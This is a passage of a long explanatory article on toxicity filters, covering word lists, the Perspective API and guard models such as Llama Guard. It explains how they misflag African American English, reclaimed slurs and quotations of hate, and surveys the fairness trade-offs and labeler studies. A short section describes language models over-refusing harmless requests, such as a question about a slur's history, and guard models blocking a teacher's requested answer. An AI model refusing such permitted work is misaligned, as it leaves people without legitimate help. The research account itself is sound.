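# How toxicity filters misjudge African American English, reclaimed slurs and writing about atrocities

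## What toxicity filters are and which speech they misread

A toxicity filter is a program that flags text likely to be hateful, abusive or obscene, so that somebody can remove it, hide it or decline to answer it. News sites run these filters on reader comments, and social networks run them on posts. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, run them on the text that goes into the models and the text that comes out. The filters catch a good deal of real abuse, but they also flag harmless writing. Recurring examples are African American English, slurs that Black and LGBTQ speakers use among themselves in a friendly way, and history or testimony that quotes hatred to record it.

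Most filters are word lists, toxicity classifiers or guard models. An invented example shows how they differ. Before a Pride parade, a lesbian posts, "Proud to march with my fellow dykes on Saturday." Her post harms nobody. She uses "dykes" as a reclaimed slur, a slur that members of the group it targets use to express pride, affection or solidarity.

### Word lists

A word list, or blocklist, is the oldest and simplest kind of filter. The program removes or blocks any text that contains a listed term, whatever the context. If "dykes" is on the list, the program blocks the Pride sentence without considering words like "proud" and "fellow". If the list has only the singular "dyke" and the program looks for exact words, the sentence gets through, but only because the plural doesn't match.

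The simplest error comes from matching a string of letters even when it falls inside a longer word. RISKS Digest (1996), a forum on computer mishaps, reported that when Doug Blackie tried to register with the internet provider AOL, the registration program rejected his home town, Scunthorpe in northern England, but accepted "Sconthorpe". The second to fifth letters of "Scunthorpe" spell an obscenity, and people have since called this kind of error the Scunthorpe problem. *Taboo toponymy*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, rates such substring searches as much more dangerous than searches for whole words.

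Whole-word matching avoids blocking Scunthorpe, but it cannot distinguish one meaning of a word from another. A dyke is also a wall that keeps out the sea, so the list that blocks the Pride sentence would also block an article on Dutch flood defenses. A similar problem appeared in March 2025, when the US Defense Department was purging its websites of diversity content. For *Pentagon flags 26,000 images for removal in DEI purge*, Copp, Baldor and Vineys (2025) examined a database of images that the department had marked for deletion. They found photos of the Enola Gay, the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, and of a California dredging project where one of the engineers had the surname Gay. The reporters inferred the cause from these results, but it is hard to think of another reason to flag the dredging photos. The department was searching for a topic rather than abuse, but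 word matching fails in the same way for both.

An operator can add exceptions for aircraft and surnames, but such exceptions don't help the Pride sentence, where "dykes" has the sense the list's author had in mind and only the speaker's purpose is different. Developers continued to use such lists after the 1990s. The makers of C4, a web corpus for training language models, dropped every page that contained a listed word.

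### Toxicity classifiers and the Perspective API

A toxicity classifier is a model trained on many thousands of comments that people have labeled as toxic or not. Training adjusts the model until its output fits those labels. The model then scores new text for how abusive it is, usually between 0 and 1. Any word can affect the score, so in the Pride sentence "proud" may lower it while "dykes" raises it.

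How much a slur raises a filter's toxicity score depends on the text it appeared in in the training data. Abusive posts are rare, making up no more than 3 percent of tweets according to a figure in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, a survey of the field by Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022). Researchers who build datasets therefore often search for abuse using lists of hateful words, and a model trained on the results can learn that the words themselves are toxic. Garg and colleagues call this lexical bias.

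An operator has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system flags a text, because the score alone doesn't remove anything. If the Pride sentence scores 0.75, a site with a threshold of 0.7 deletes it and a site with a threshold of 0.9 leaves it up, even though both run the same model.

Much of the research on filter errors concerns one classifier, the Perspective API, a service that other programs query over the internet. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched it in 2017 and offered it for free. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective, reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

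Their review is a critical one, and some of its points bear on how far to trust the older evidence:

- Perspective scored a text in isolation, with no information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what. The Pride sentence would get the same score from a lesbian and from someone mocking her.
- In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic.
- The score did not correspond to severity or to the share of people who would object, and researchers picked their thresholds study by study, often without reporting them.
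- Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49 percent. Two papers that report Perspective scores from different years may in effect have tested different filters.

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after December 31, 2026, according to the *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* on the service's website. Jigsaw is not offering users direct help in moving to another tool. It says it is closing the service because AI capabilities have evolved and there is less demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

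### Guard models

Many platforms are replacing classifiers with guard models. A guard model is a language model trained or prompted to judge whether a prompt or reply breaks a written safety policy. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes several, each given the policy in a different way.

Google's ShieldGemma takes a text and a policy written in plain English. It outputs the probability that the answer to "does this break the policy?" is "Yes" rather than "No", and Chance and Chang count anything above 0.5 as a violation. The hate speech policy explicitly prohibits racial slurs and permits positive references to a protected group. The Pride sentence contains a slur that isn't racial and refers to lesbians positively, so the written policy doesn't determine whether it is a violation, and the result depends on the model's training.

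Meta's Llama Guard 3 sorts unsafe text into 14 hazard categories. Its hate category covers text that "demeans or dehumanizes people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics". The Pride sentence does neither, so it should pass. WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI, gives three yes-or-no answers: whether the user's request is harmful, whether the model's reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. It does not identify which part of its policy a text has broken.

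Chance and Chang tested how these models handle reclaimed slurs, using 300 social media posts that contained the n-word, the f-word for gay men or the b-word for women. Llama Guard 3 assigned reclaimed and derogatory posts to largely the same hazard categories. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as a harmful request, but its developers built it for conversations with chatbots, not freestanding posts, so the test was somewhat unfair. The researchers also added a line to ShieldGemma's policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average probability of a violation then fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the model became more lenient overall rather than better at telling the two apart, and warn that more real abuse could get through. A guard model may therefore still flag the Pride sentence even when its policy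 plainly allows it.

### African American English

African American English (AAE) is a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak, some as their first variety and others as a second. Linguists also use the terms African American Language and African American Vernacular English. People of all ages speak it. APiCS's *Survey chapter*, part of an online atlas of language structures, suggests that the public came to see it as slang partly because research in the 1960s and 1970s focused on inner-city teenage boys.

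The grammar of African American English marks distinctions that mainstream English expresses with adverbs. "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, not that she is singing now. This habitual "be" has strict conditions. In a pair of examples from APiCS, speakers accept "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" but not the same sentence about one particular pool, because a pool that never moves can't be there only from time to time.

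Speakers can also leave out "is" and "are". The linguist Lisa Green, in *African American English / Predicative noun phrases*, gives "She a teacher" alongside "She is a teacher". *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026), a study of speech recognition, points out that the omission follows a rule, affecting only the present tense and never "was" or "were". Speakers almost always keep the "am" in "I'm".

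A third feature is multiple negation, where several negative words express a single "not". *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) gives the example "can't nobody tell you it wasn't meant for you". Many other English dialects do this within a clause. According to ORAAL's *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, a University of Oregon resource, AAE can also carry the negation across clauses.

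A word list can't detect grammar, so it flags AAE only for vocabulary, especially the n-word. Classifiers and guard models can learn any pattern that appeared alongside toxic labels in their training data, including inoffensive grammar such as a missing "is".

### Reclaimed slurs, and use against mention

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), the study that produced the 300 posts, uses the philosopher Robin Jeshion's distinction between two kinds of reclamation. Pride reclamation expresses dignity and honor in belonging to the group, as the Pride sentence does. Insular reclamation expresses camaraderie inside the group, as in "Where are you, dyke, the bar's packed", from one friend to another. Insular reclamation is probably harder for a filter to classify correctly. A proud post tends to have words like "proud" and "march" around the slur, whereas the message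 to the friend has the same form as an insult and only the relationship makes it affectionate.

People find these cases hard too. Chance and colleagues had 21 members of the affected communities label the posts, and the labelers agreed only slightly more often than they would have at random. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement, was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. The researchers recruited through professional networks in AI and do not claim that the group was representative. Still, a community often has no single verdict to compare with a filter's. The labelers also judged whether they would report each post if its author were a member of the group and if the author were an outsider. Perspective's scores were closer to the answers for an outsider, except on the b-word.

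Writing about atrocities raises a separate problem because filters confuse what philosophers call use and mention. Someone who shouts a slur at a stranger uses it to insult, while a historian who quotes it from a propaganda poster, or a survivor who reports what the guards shouted, mentions it. For example, Hartmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which Perspective labeled counterspeech (replies that argue against hatred) as hateful.

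Mention, where a writer reports someone else's words, should in principle be easier to recognize than the use of a reclaimed slur. Quotation marks, a date or a verb such as "called" often signal mention. But the text frequently doesn't show whether a writer who uses a reclaimed slur belongs to the group it refers to.

### Counting the errors

The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that a filter flags. The miss rate is the share of harmful texts that it lets through. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the miss rate, so an operator who uses the same filter but wants fewer wrongful removals must leave more abuse up.

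A filter with a low false positive rate can still make many mistakes. For example, a filter might have a false positive rate of 5 percent and a miss rate of 20 percent. If it checks 10,000 tweets and 3 percent are harmful, it will flag 240 of the 300 harmful tweets and 485 of the 9,700 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its flags will be wrong.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement. It is useful when plain accuracy makes a filter look better than it is. About 59 percent of the posts in Chance and Chang's test were reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right 59 percent of the time but have a kappa of 0. The systems in that test had kappas between −0.10 and 0.30 when compared with the majority view of the community labelers.

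### Where filters act on a language model

A social network may check a post with one filter, but a language model has filters at several points, and mistakes at each point do different damage.

Developers may use a pretraining filter to remove text from the data before they train a model on it. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective for this. If the filter removes text by mistake, users see no sign of it, but the model has less information about the people who wrote that text.

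Developers then train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. No separate program blocks them, and there is no word list or score to inspect. Researchers use the term over-refusal when the model refuses a harmless request, such as a question about the history of a slur.

Once the model is in service, a guard model can check each prompt before the language model answers and each reply before the user receives it. A teacher's question may pass the first check, but the second may block the answer because it quotes the source the teacher asked about. Harmless text must pass all of these filters, so their errors can add up.

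Researchers also use toxicity scores to grade finished models, and Hartmann and colleagues count 61 papers that used Perspective this way. A developer who filters training data with Perspective and then grades the model with it cannot detect the filter's mistakes from the grade. For example, a model that has learned to avoid reclaimed slurs altogether will score as less toxic.

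## Why a filter that is accurate on average can fail one group more

### What rare abuse does to a filter's flags

Suppose that 1 percent of 10,000 posts are hateful, rather than the 3 percent assumed in the earlier example, and that a filter catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It flags 90 hateful posts and 495 harmless ones, so about 15 percent of its flags are right. Now suppose another 10,000 posts come from a group whose ordinary speech resembles abuse. The share of hateful posts is the same, but the filter wrongly flags 10 percent of the harmless ones. It still catches 90 hateful posts but also flags 990 harmless ones, so only about 8 percent of its flags are right.

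The difference in error rates hardly affects overall accuracy. If the group writes a tenth of the posts on a site, the filter classifies 94.5 percent of all posts correctly, compared with 95 percent if it made the same errors for everyone. Yet members of the group have harmless posts removed at twice the rate of other users.

One percent is, if anything, a high figure for hate. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label random samples totaling 240,000 tweets from one day in September 2022. Hateful tweets made up 0.7 percent on average, less than 2 percent in every language and country, and 0.5 percent in the US. At the US rate, 92 percent of flags would be wrong even for the filter with the 5 percent false positive rate.

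Most test sets hide this problem because they contain far more hate than ordinary traffic does. Tonneau and colleagues measured models' average precision, which is roughly the share of flags that are right, averaged over strict and lenient thresholds. It was 87.2 percent on a suite of short test cases, 40 percent on academic datasets and 9.4 percent on the random tweets. Some of that drop reflects differences in how common hate is, since even random guessing scores better where there is more of it. But the models also gave very high scores to insults and swearing that attacked no group.

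### Why harmless text from one group scores higher

One cause is lexical bias, which begins when a word is more common in abusive training examples than in harmless ones. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) presented a dataset of 1.8 million online comments with toxicity labels. Raters called 8 percent of all the comments toxic, but 28 percent of those that mentioned gay people. With no information about a comment, the best estimate of its chance of being labelled toxic is therefore 8 percent. If the comment contains the word "gay", an estimate closer to 28 percent will be more accurate on average, so training strengthens the word's effect on the score. That effect carries over to harmless comments unless other words bring the score back down, and a short comment such as "I am a gay man", which scored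 as toxic in Jigsaw's early tests, has few other words that could.

The imbalance can be much larger. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) found that 85 percent of sentences containing neutral words for minority groups in HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, were labeled as hate. They also tested five commercial moderation services by replacing only such words with their majority counterparts. Words for LGBTQ people raised the average hate score in every service. Words for Latino people mostly lowered it slightly compared with "white", so minority status alone does not produce the effect.

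The best evidence that training data is responsible comes from Jigsaw's attempt to fix the problem by adding harmless comments containing some of the affected words to Perspective's training data. Lucas Dixon and others had described this remedy in 2018. Scores then improved for short comments about most groups, but not for those about Black or Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no comments.

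Biased labels have a similar effect and are harder to detect. Suppose labelers mark 100 of every 1,000 harmless posts in African American English as toxic because the grammar sounds aggressive to them. A model that reproduces their labels perfectly will wrongly flag 10 percent of the harmless posts. If the developers test it against labels from the same people, they will measure a false positive rate of zero, and collecting more labels from those people won't help. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes the same problem in criminal justice. American police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor drug offenses, so a model that predicts arrests can overstate how often Black people will reoffend.

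The remaining cause is that the text doesn't show who is speaking or to whom. Suppose 100 people send the message "Where are you, dyke, the bar's packed", 80 of them to a friend and 20 to harass a stranger. A filter that receives only the text must give all 100 messages the same score, and the most accurate score is 0.2, the share that are harassment. If the threshold for deletion is above 0.2, all 20 insults get through, and if it is lower, the filter also deletes the 80 friendly messages. Better training on text cannot change this, because the messages are identical. Groups that use reclaimed slurs write more such messages, so they suffer more of the resulting errors. Platforms often have information that would help, such as a user's history and the rest of the conversation.

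### Why one threshold gives groups different error rates

Even if developers have corrected the data and the labels and the score is now calibrated, error rates can still differ between groups. Calibration means that 60 percent of texts with a score of 0.6 are toxic, whichever group they concern. In an invented sample of 1,000 comments about gay people, 100 score 0.6 and the rest score 0. In another 1,000 comments, about gardening, only 20 score 0.6 and the rest score 0. A threshold of 0.5 flags all 120. Of the 100 flagged comments about gay people, 40 are harmless, which gives a false positive rate of 4.3 percent (40 of 940 harmless comments). Of the 20 about gardening, 8 are harmless, which gives a rate of 0.8 percent (8 of 988).

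Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality, and argue that accurate scores will normally produce different error rates when risk is distributed differently across groups, so a gap in false positive rates does not prove that the scores are biased. The argument is sound, but their main examples are loans and bail, where the person who poses the risk is also the person the decision affects. In comment moderation, these are often different people. Comments about gay people are toxic more often partly because other people attack gay people, and some of the 40 wrongful flags will fall on gay people writing about their own lives.

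Corbett-Davies and Goel also warn that calibration is a weak guarantee. A bank that looks only at an applicant's neighborhood can have calibrated scores and still turn away creditworthy people who live in poor areas. Similarly, a filter that looks only for slurs can have calibrated scores and still flag harmless uses of them.

An operator can't remove a gap between two groups by moving the threshold if one group's scores are higher throughout. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran the public classifier toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in mainstream English. The tweets in African American English scored 0.28 on average and the others 0.15, and the classifier flagged more of the former at every threshold except the extremes. Ghimire counted every tweet as harmless, though, so the comparison can't separate biased scores from a difference in how much real abuse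 each sample contained.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

In general, no filter can provide both a calibrated score and equal error rates across groups. The proof came out of a dispute about COMPAS, a score used in courts to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica found that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Defenders of COMPAS replied, also correctly, that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

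*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) sets out three conditions. For a toxicity filter, they require that scores are calibrated within each group, that harmless texts have the same average score in both groups, and that toxic texts have the same average score in both groups. The paper proves that all three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate (share of toxic texts).

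The core of the argument is short. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its harmless texts and y the average score of its toxic ones. If the score is calibrated, the average over the whole group equals p:

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

This rearranges to x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p). If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect (x = 0 and y = 1).

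Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a matching result for yes-or-no decisions. Write PPV for the share of flags that are right. Then, for any filter and any group:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − miss rate)

The example at the start of this section had a base rate of 1 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent, which matches the formula. If the base rate doubles to 2 percent while the miss rate and the share of flags that are right stay the same, the false positive rate rises to 10 percent. So a doubled false positive rate can mean that a filter misreads a group's language, or that its flags are equally reliable for a group whose texts are hateful twice as often.

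Some gaps can still be avoided. If half the flags were right and the filter missed 20 percent of hate, the same doubling of the base rate would raise the false positive rate only from 0.8 to 1.6 percent. Hate is so rare on Twitter that a gap of ten percentage points can arise only where most flags are wrong, and an operator can reduce the share of wrong flags.

Which condition to give up depends on what happens after a flag. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal miss rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look. Equal false positive rates matter more for detention, where a false positive means someone is held without cause. A filter that sends posts to a human moderator is more like the screening test, and one that deletes them automatically is more like detention.

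Another option is to set a separate threshold for each group. In an example from the same work, a shared threshold of 0.50 gives the first group a false positive rate of 26.7 percent and a miss rate of 28.2 percent, while the second group's rates are 9.3 and 52.6 percent. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 brings its rates to 26.9 and 26.6 percent, close to the first group's. But a text that scores 0.4 is then allowed in the first group and blocked in the second, and the operator has to know which group each text belongs to.

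### Measuring errors group by group

Error rates change with the threshold, so Borkan and colleagues proposed measures that don't depend on one. Three of them use AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. For each group, they compare comments that mention it with the "background", the comments that don't. The last two columns below give results for the word "homosexual" under Perspective's first toxicity model and a later one, on simple sentences the researchers generated from templates.

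| Measure | Comments compared | Errors that a low value predicts | First model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Toxic and harmless, both mentioning the group | Both kinds, within the group | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Toxic background, harmless mentioning the group | Wrongful flags | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Harmless background, toxic mentioning the group | Missed abuse | 1.0 | 1.0 |

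The first model separated toxic from harmless sentences about homosexuality almost perfectly. But more often than not, it gave harmless sentences about homosexuality higher toxicity scores than toxic sentences on other subjects, so no single threshold could have worked for both groups of sentences.

Two further measures, the Average Equality Gaps, compare a group's harmless comments with harmless background comments, and its toxic comments with toxic background comments. They run from −0.5 to 0.5, and 0 means the group's scores are neither higher nor lower than the background's. For harmless sentences with "homosexual", the gap was 0.5 under the first model and still 0.45 under the later one. Jigsaw's repair had lowered the scores of most of these sentences below those of the toxic ones, but not to the level of other harmless text.

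These measures sort comments by the group each one mentions, not by who wrote it. A post in African American English that names no group therefore goes into the background set, where a wrongful flag counts as an ordinary error rather than as a sign of bias.

The measures also don't test calibration. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a small classifier on the same collection of comments and measured how far its scores were from the actual share of toxic comments. The average error was 0.013 overall, but 0.095 for comments about Black people and 0.144 for comments about Jewish people. The figure for Jewish people rests on only 83 comments, so chance probably accounts for part of it. Choosing a separate threshold for each group hardly helped. For comments about white people, the gap between their error rate and the background's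 fell only from 19.9 to 19.7 percentage points. Some harmless comments scored as high as toxic ones, such as "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks", which scored 0.68.

### Do wrongful flags and missed abuse share a cause?

In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) argue that filters classify messages by vocabulary and surface form, not by what the messages do. A harmless message that looks like abuse therefore gets flagged, while a polite request that a child keep a conversation secret gets through. The researchers add that both errors tend to affect the same communities, because a filter that misreads a community's ordinary speech has often had no exposure to the abuse aimed at that community.

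Sabadin, Harding and Kingston have a commercial interest in this view, which they disclose. Sabadin and Harding are founders and executives of Tuteliq, a company that develops systems to detect harmful behavior in online conversations, and Kingston is a senior advisor to it. They also concede that the overlap between communities is mostly an inference, since the evidence on the two errors comes largely from different populations.

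They warn that a remedy for one error can worsen the other, and Surana's experiment supports this. When Surana gave comments about rarer groups more weight in training, BPSN AUC rose for all eight groups, which should mean fewer wrongful flags. But BNSP AUC fell for every group with enough data to measure it, which should mean more missed abuse. For comments about women, it fell from 0.95 to 0.85. Subgroup AUC did not change, so the classifier flagged these comments less readily without getting better at telling abuse from harmless speech.

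Some groups suffer only one of the errors, and the claim about communities would be wrong if many did. In the audit of five commercial services, Hartmann and colleagues found both errors for LGBTQ people. For disabled people, the main problem with most services was missed hate, and the services also tended to under-protect Asian and Latino people. This pattern is still compatible with filters that decide by form, because one cause can leave different groups with different problems. Words for Latino people, for example, barely raise a score, which may be why filters miss hate against them.

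A more serious objection is that gaps in training data could explain much of the same evidence. In *HateDay*, detection worked better where the groups covered by existing datasets matched those people actually attacked (a correlation of 0.76 across twelve samples), while the amount of training data made no significant difference. Sabadin and colleagues reply that a shortage of data can't be the whole problem, because African American English is a variety of the best-resourced language in the field. English does have plenty of data overall, but a model may have seen millions of English comments and very few harmless ones in African American English.

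They also make the testable prediction that a filter that recognizes what a message does should rank harmful messages above harmless look-alikes about as well as a native speaker can. When they tested five systems in eleven languages, 51 of the 55 combinations fell short. That shows the systems are worse than people at the task, but not why. A filter would also fall short if it knew too little of the language or lacked context. For example, "don't tell your mum about our chats" can come from a predator or from an older brother planning a surprise present, and no analysis of the words alone can distinguish them.

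A better test would be to train a filter on more examples of abuse against one group and change nothing else. If it then missed less of that abuse but made just as many wrongful flags, the two kinds of error would have at least partly separate causes for that group.

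## Experiments on the people who label text as toxic

Most people who label text for classifiers are crowdworkers, who rate short texts online for a small fee and usually see only the text. Some may mistake African American English for abuse.

### Offensive labels on African American English

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues looked for such bias in two collections of tweets that researchers often use to train classifiers. Crowdworkers had labeled the roughly 25,000 tweets in one collection as hate speech, offensive or neither. The other collection had about 100,000 tweets labeled hateful, abusive, spam or none. To find tweets in African American English, the researchers used a program that uses a tweet's words to estimate how likely it is to be in that dialect.

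The higher the estimate, the more often workers had called the tweet offensive (a correlation of 0.42) or abusive (0.35). The correlations were much weaker for the harsher labels, at 0.14 for "hateful" and −0.06 for "hate speech". No single word explains the main result. When the researchers removed all the tweets containing a particular word and recalculated, repeating this for each word, almost all the correlations held. The exception was "hateful", whose correlation fell to 0.05 without the tweets that contained the n-word ending in "-a".

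These correlations don't show that the workers were unfair, because the tweets in African American English may really have been ruder than the rest. This is quite likely in the smaller collection. Its makers began their search with 1,000 terms from a database of hate speech, and many speakers of African American English were probably included because they used one of those terms.

Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. The classifier trained on the smaller collection flagged as offensive 46 percent of the African American English test tweets that workers had not labeled offensive. For tweets in what the researchers call white-aligned English, the rate was 9 percent. With the larger collection and the label "abusive," the rates were 26 and 4.5 percent. Workers may have given some of these tweets the harsher label instead, so not every flag was necessarily a mistake.

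These false flags did not show up in the accuracy figures. The classifier trained on the smaller collection correctly labeled 94 percent of the tweets in African American English and 88 percent of the white-aligned ones. It could be that accurate on tweets in African American English, despite so many false flags, only because workers had called at least seven in eight of those tweets offensive, which left few inoffensive ones to flag wrongly.

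In a separate collection of 56 million tweets, the classifiers were more than twice as likely to label a tweet offensive or abusive if it was in African American English. In another collection, where users had reported their own race, the classifiers were 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet "offensive" if it came from an African American user rather than a white user. Interpreting these gaps as bias requires assuming that the average tweet is equally toxic in both varieties of English, which Sap and colleagues state but do not test.

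### Telling labelers the dialect

An experiment in the same study gives better evidence about the workers. In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" just means "I saw him yesterday", but Perspective scored the first sentence 95 percent toxic and the second 6 percent. Sap and colleagues tested whether people would judge such tweets differently if they knew the dialect.

They gave 1,351 tweets to three separate groups of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site. About three-quarters of the workers were white. One group saw only the tweet. The second also read that an AI system had classified the tweet as African American English, and the third read that the author was probably Black. Five workers in each group rated each tweet. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

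| What the workers saw | Workers | Could offend anyone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 110 | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 143 | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 81 | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information produced a statistically significant drop on the broader question, but only the author's race made a significant difference on personal offense.

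Everyone saw the same tweets, so the labels depended partly on what the workers had read about the author. But the instructions also told these workers that some words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and gave the suffix "-ass" and a form of the n-word as examples that are harmless in African American English. Some workers may have followed this advice. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that others may not have wanted to seem prejudiced. A company that only wants better labels may not care which explanation is right, since such instructions cost almost nothing.

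The sample included abusive tweets, and the results combine them with harmless ones, so workers who knew the dialect may have excused real abuse too. ShieldGemma became more lenient overall when Chance and Chang added a line about reclaimed language to its policy, and people might respond to such an instruction the same way.

### Labelers' beliefs and labelers' race

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied what kind of person rates African American English as toxic. In the first of two studies, 641 Americans rated how offensive and how racist the same 15 posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five contained swearing, and five were in African American English without swearing or slurs, such as one that began "ain't no problem in cutting ppl off". The participants also filled in questionnaires, including what the researchers call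 a scale of racist beliefs, which measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

People who scored high on the scale rated the prejudiced posts as much less racist. The correlation was −0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation between participants. They also rated the posts in African American English as more racist, but that correlation was only 0.09, accounting for less than 1 percent of the variation. No belief predicted how offensive participants found those posts. Sabadin and colleagues are right that people with racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, but the effect in this study was tiny compared with the same people's leniency toward the prejudiced posts.

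The second study was closer to ordinary labeling. Its 173 participants rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post, and this time the posts could contain swearing and slurs. Conservative participants rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. The link between conservatism and racism ratings was more than twice as strong for posts that contained the n-word in its "-a" form.

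The researchers expected white participants to rate African American English as more toxic than Black participants did, but neither study found a difference. In the first, the gap in offensiveness ratings was 0.14 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. That study had only about 80 Black participants, so it may have missed a small gap, though probably not a large one. Black Americans differ in how they perceive African American English, and many don't speak it.

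A company that recruits Black labelers to correct its labels on African American English may therefore see little change. Sap and colleagues suggest recruiting people who speak or understand African American English, or giving labelers the kind of information used in the 2019 experiment. Participants' race made more difference to ratings of the prejudiced posts, which Black participants rated as slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5).

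### Hiring labelers from the group concerned

People often propose having members of a group label the text that concerns them. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues tried this at Google and Jigsaw with 25,500 comments from news sites. One pool of raters was African American, one was LGBTQ, and a control pool was neither. Five people from each pool rated every comment.

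On average, the African American and control pools were about equally likely to call a comment toxic, and the control pool's odds of doing so were about 4 percent lower than the LGBTQ pool's. But the pools disagreed about individual comments, in both directions. On 12 percent of comments, the mean ratings of the African American and control pools differed by at least one point on a four-point scale, and 71 percent of those comments mentioned an identity group. Four out of five control raters found "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, and no LGBTQ rater did. When a comment called homosexuality a deviation from normal human behavior, all the LGBTQ raters found it toxic and none of the control raters did.

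The study may understate the differences because raters had to answer at least 75 percent of a screening test the way the researchers thought correct, which probably removed some people with a different idea of toxicity. The study used comments that mentioned the two groups, regardless of who wrote them, so it doesn't test African American English or reclaimed slurs.

Training a filter on one group's labels can also make it worse for another group. Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier on each pool's labels and compared the classifiers' BPSN AUC, where a low value predicts wrongful flags. The classifier trained on LGBTQ raters' labels scored higher than the control classifier on sentences containing "gay", "queer", "homosexual" or "muslim". The one trained on African American raters' labels scored higher than the control on "muslim" but lower on "gay" and "queer".

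Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, found a larger gap. For each of 6,822 posts about eight groups, three members of the group and three outsiders judged how toxic the post would be to that group. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 percent of posts. Usually outsiders saw harm that members did not, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ people and Jewish people. For posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw. Suvarna and colleagues conclude that members' labels should be the gold standard.

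Some of that 27.5 percent must be due to chance, because panels of three are so small. If 60 percent of a community would call a post toxic, two panels of three drawn at random from that community will reach opposite majority verdicts 46 percent of the time. But chance can't easily explain why outsiders so often erred in the same direction, so part of the gap is probably real. The experiment is also limited because a language model generated the posts, so none of them was written by a member of the group speaking to friends.

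Two reanalyses of older datasets seem to disagree about whether a rater's identity matters. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) adjusted for how strict each rater was, because one strict person's many ratings can otherwise look like a trait of that person's group. After this adjustment, no trait such as race or gender had a clear effect of its own in the two datasets they analyzed in full. Most of the remaining effects came from the wording, such as the number of hateful words in a post. But in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) found in four datasets that race and gender help explain why raters disagree about a comment.

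Both can be right, because if women rate one comment more harshly and men the next, their averages can match even though they disagree on both. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos warn that such disagreements cancel out when researchers combine comments, and the rater pools at Google and Jigsaw showed much the same pattern. In those pools, hiring raters from the group would affect which comments get flagged more than the number flagged.

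### Disagreement inside the group

Chance and colleagues tested the proposal on reclaimed slurs, where members' knowledge should help most. From about 12,000 tweets and some older datasets, they chose 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs, that a classifier had rated either highly toxic or not toxic. Fifty-four people signed up through networks for Black, queer and women researchers in AI, and 21 finished the task. Nine labeled the b-word posts, six the f-word posts and six the n-word posts.

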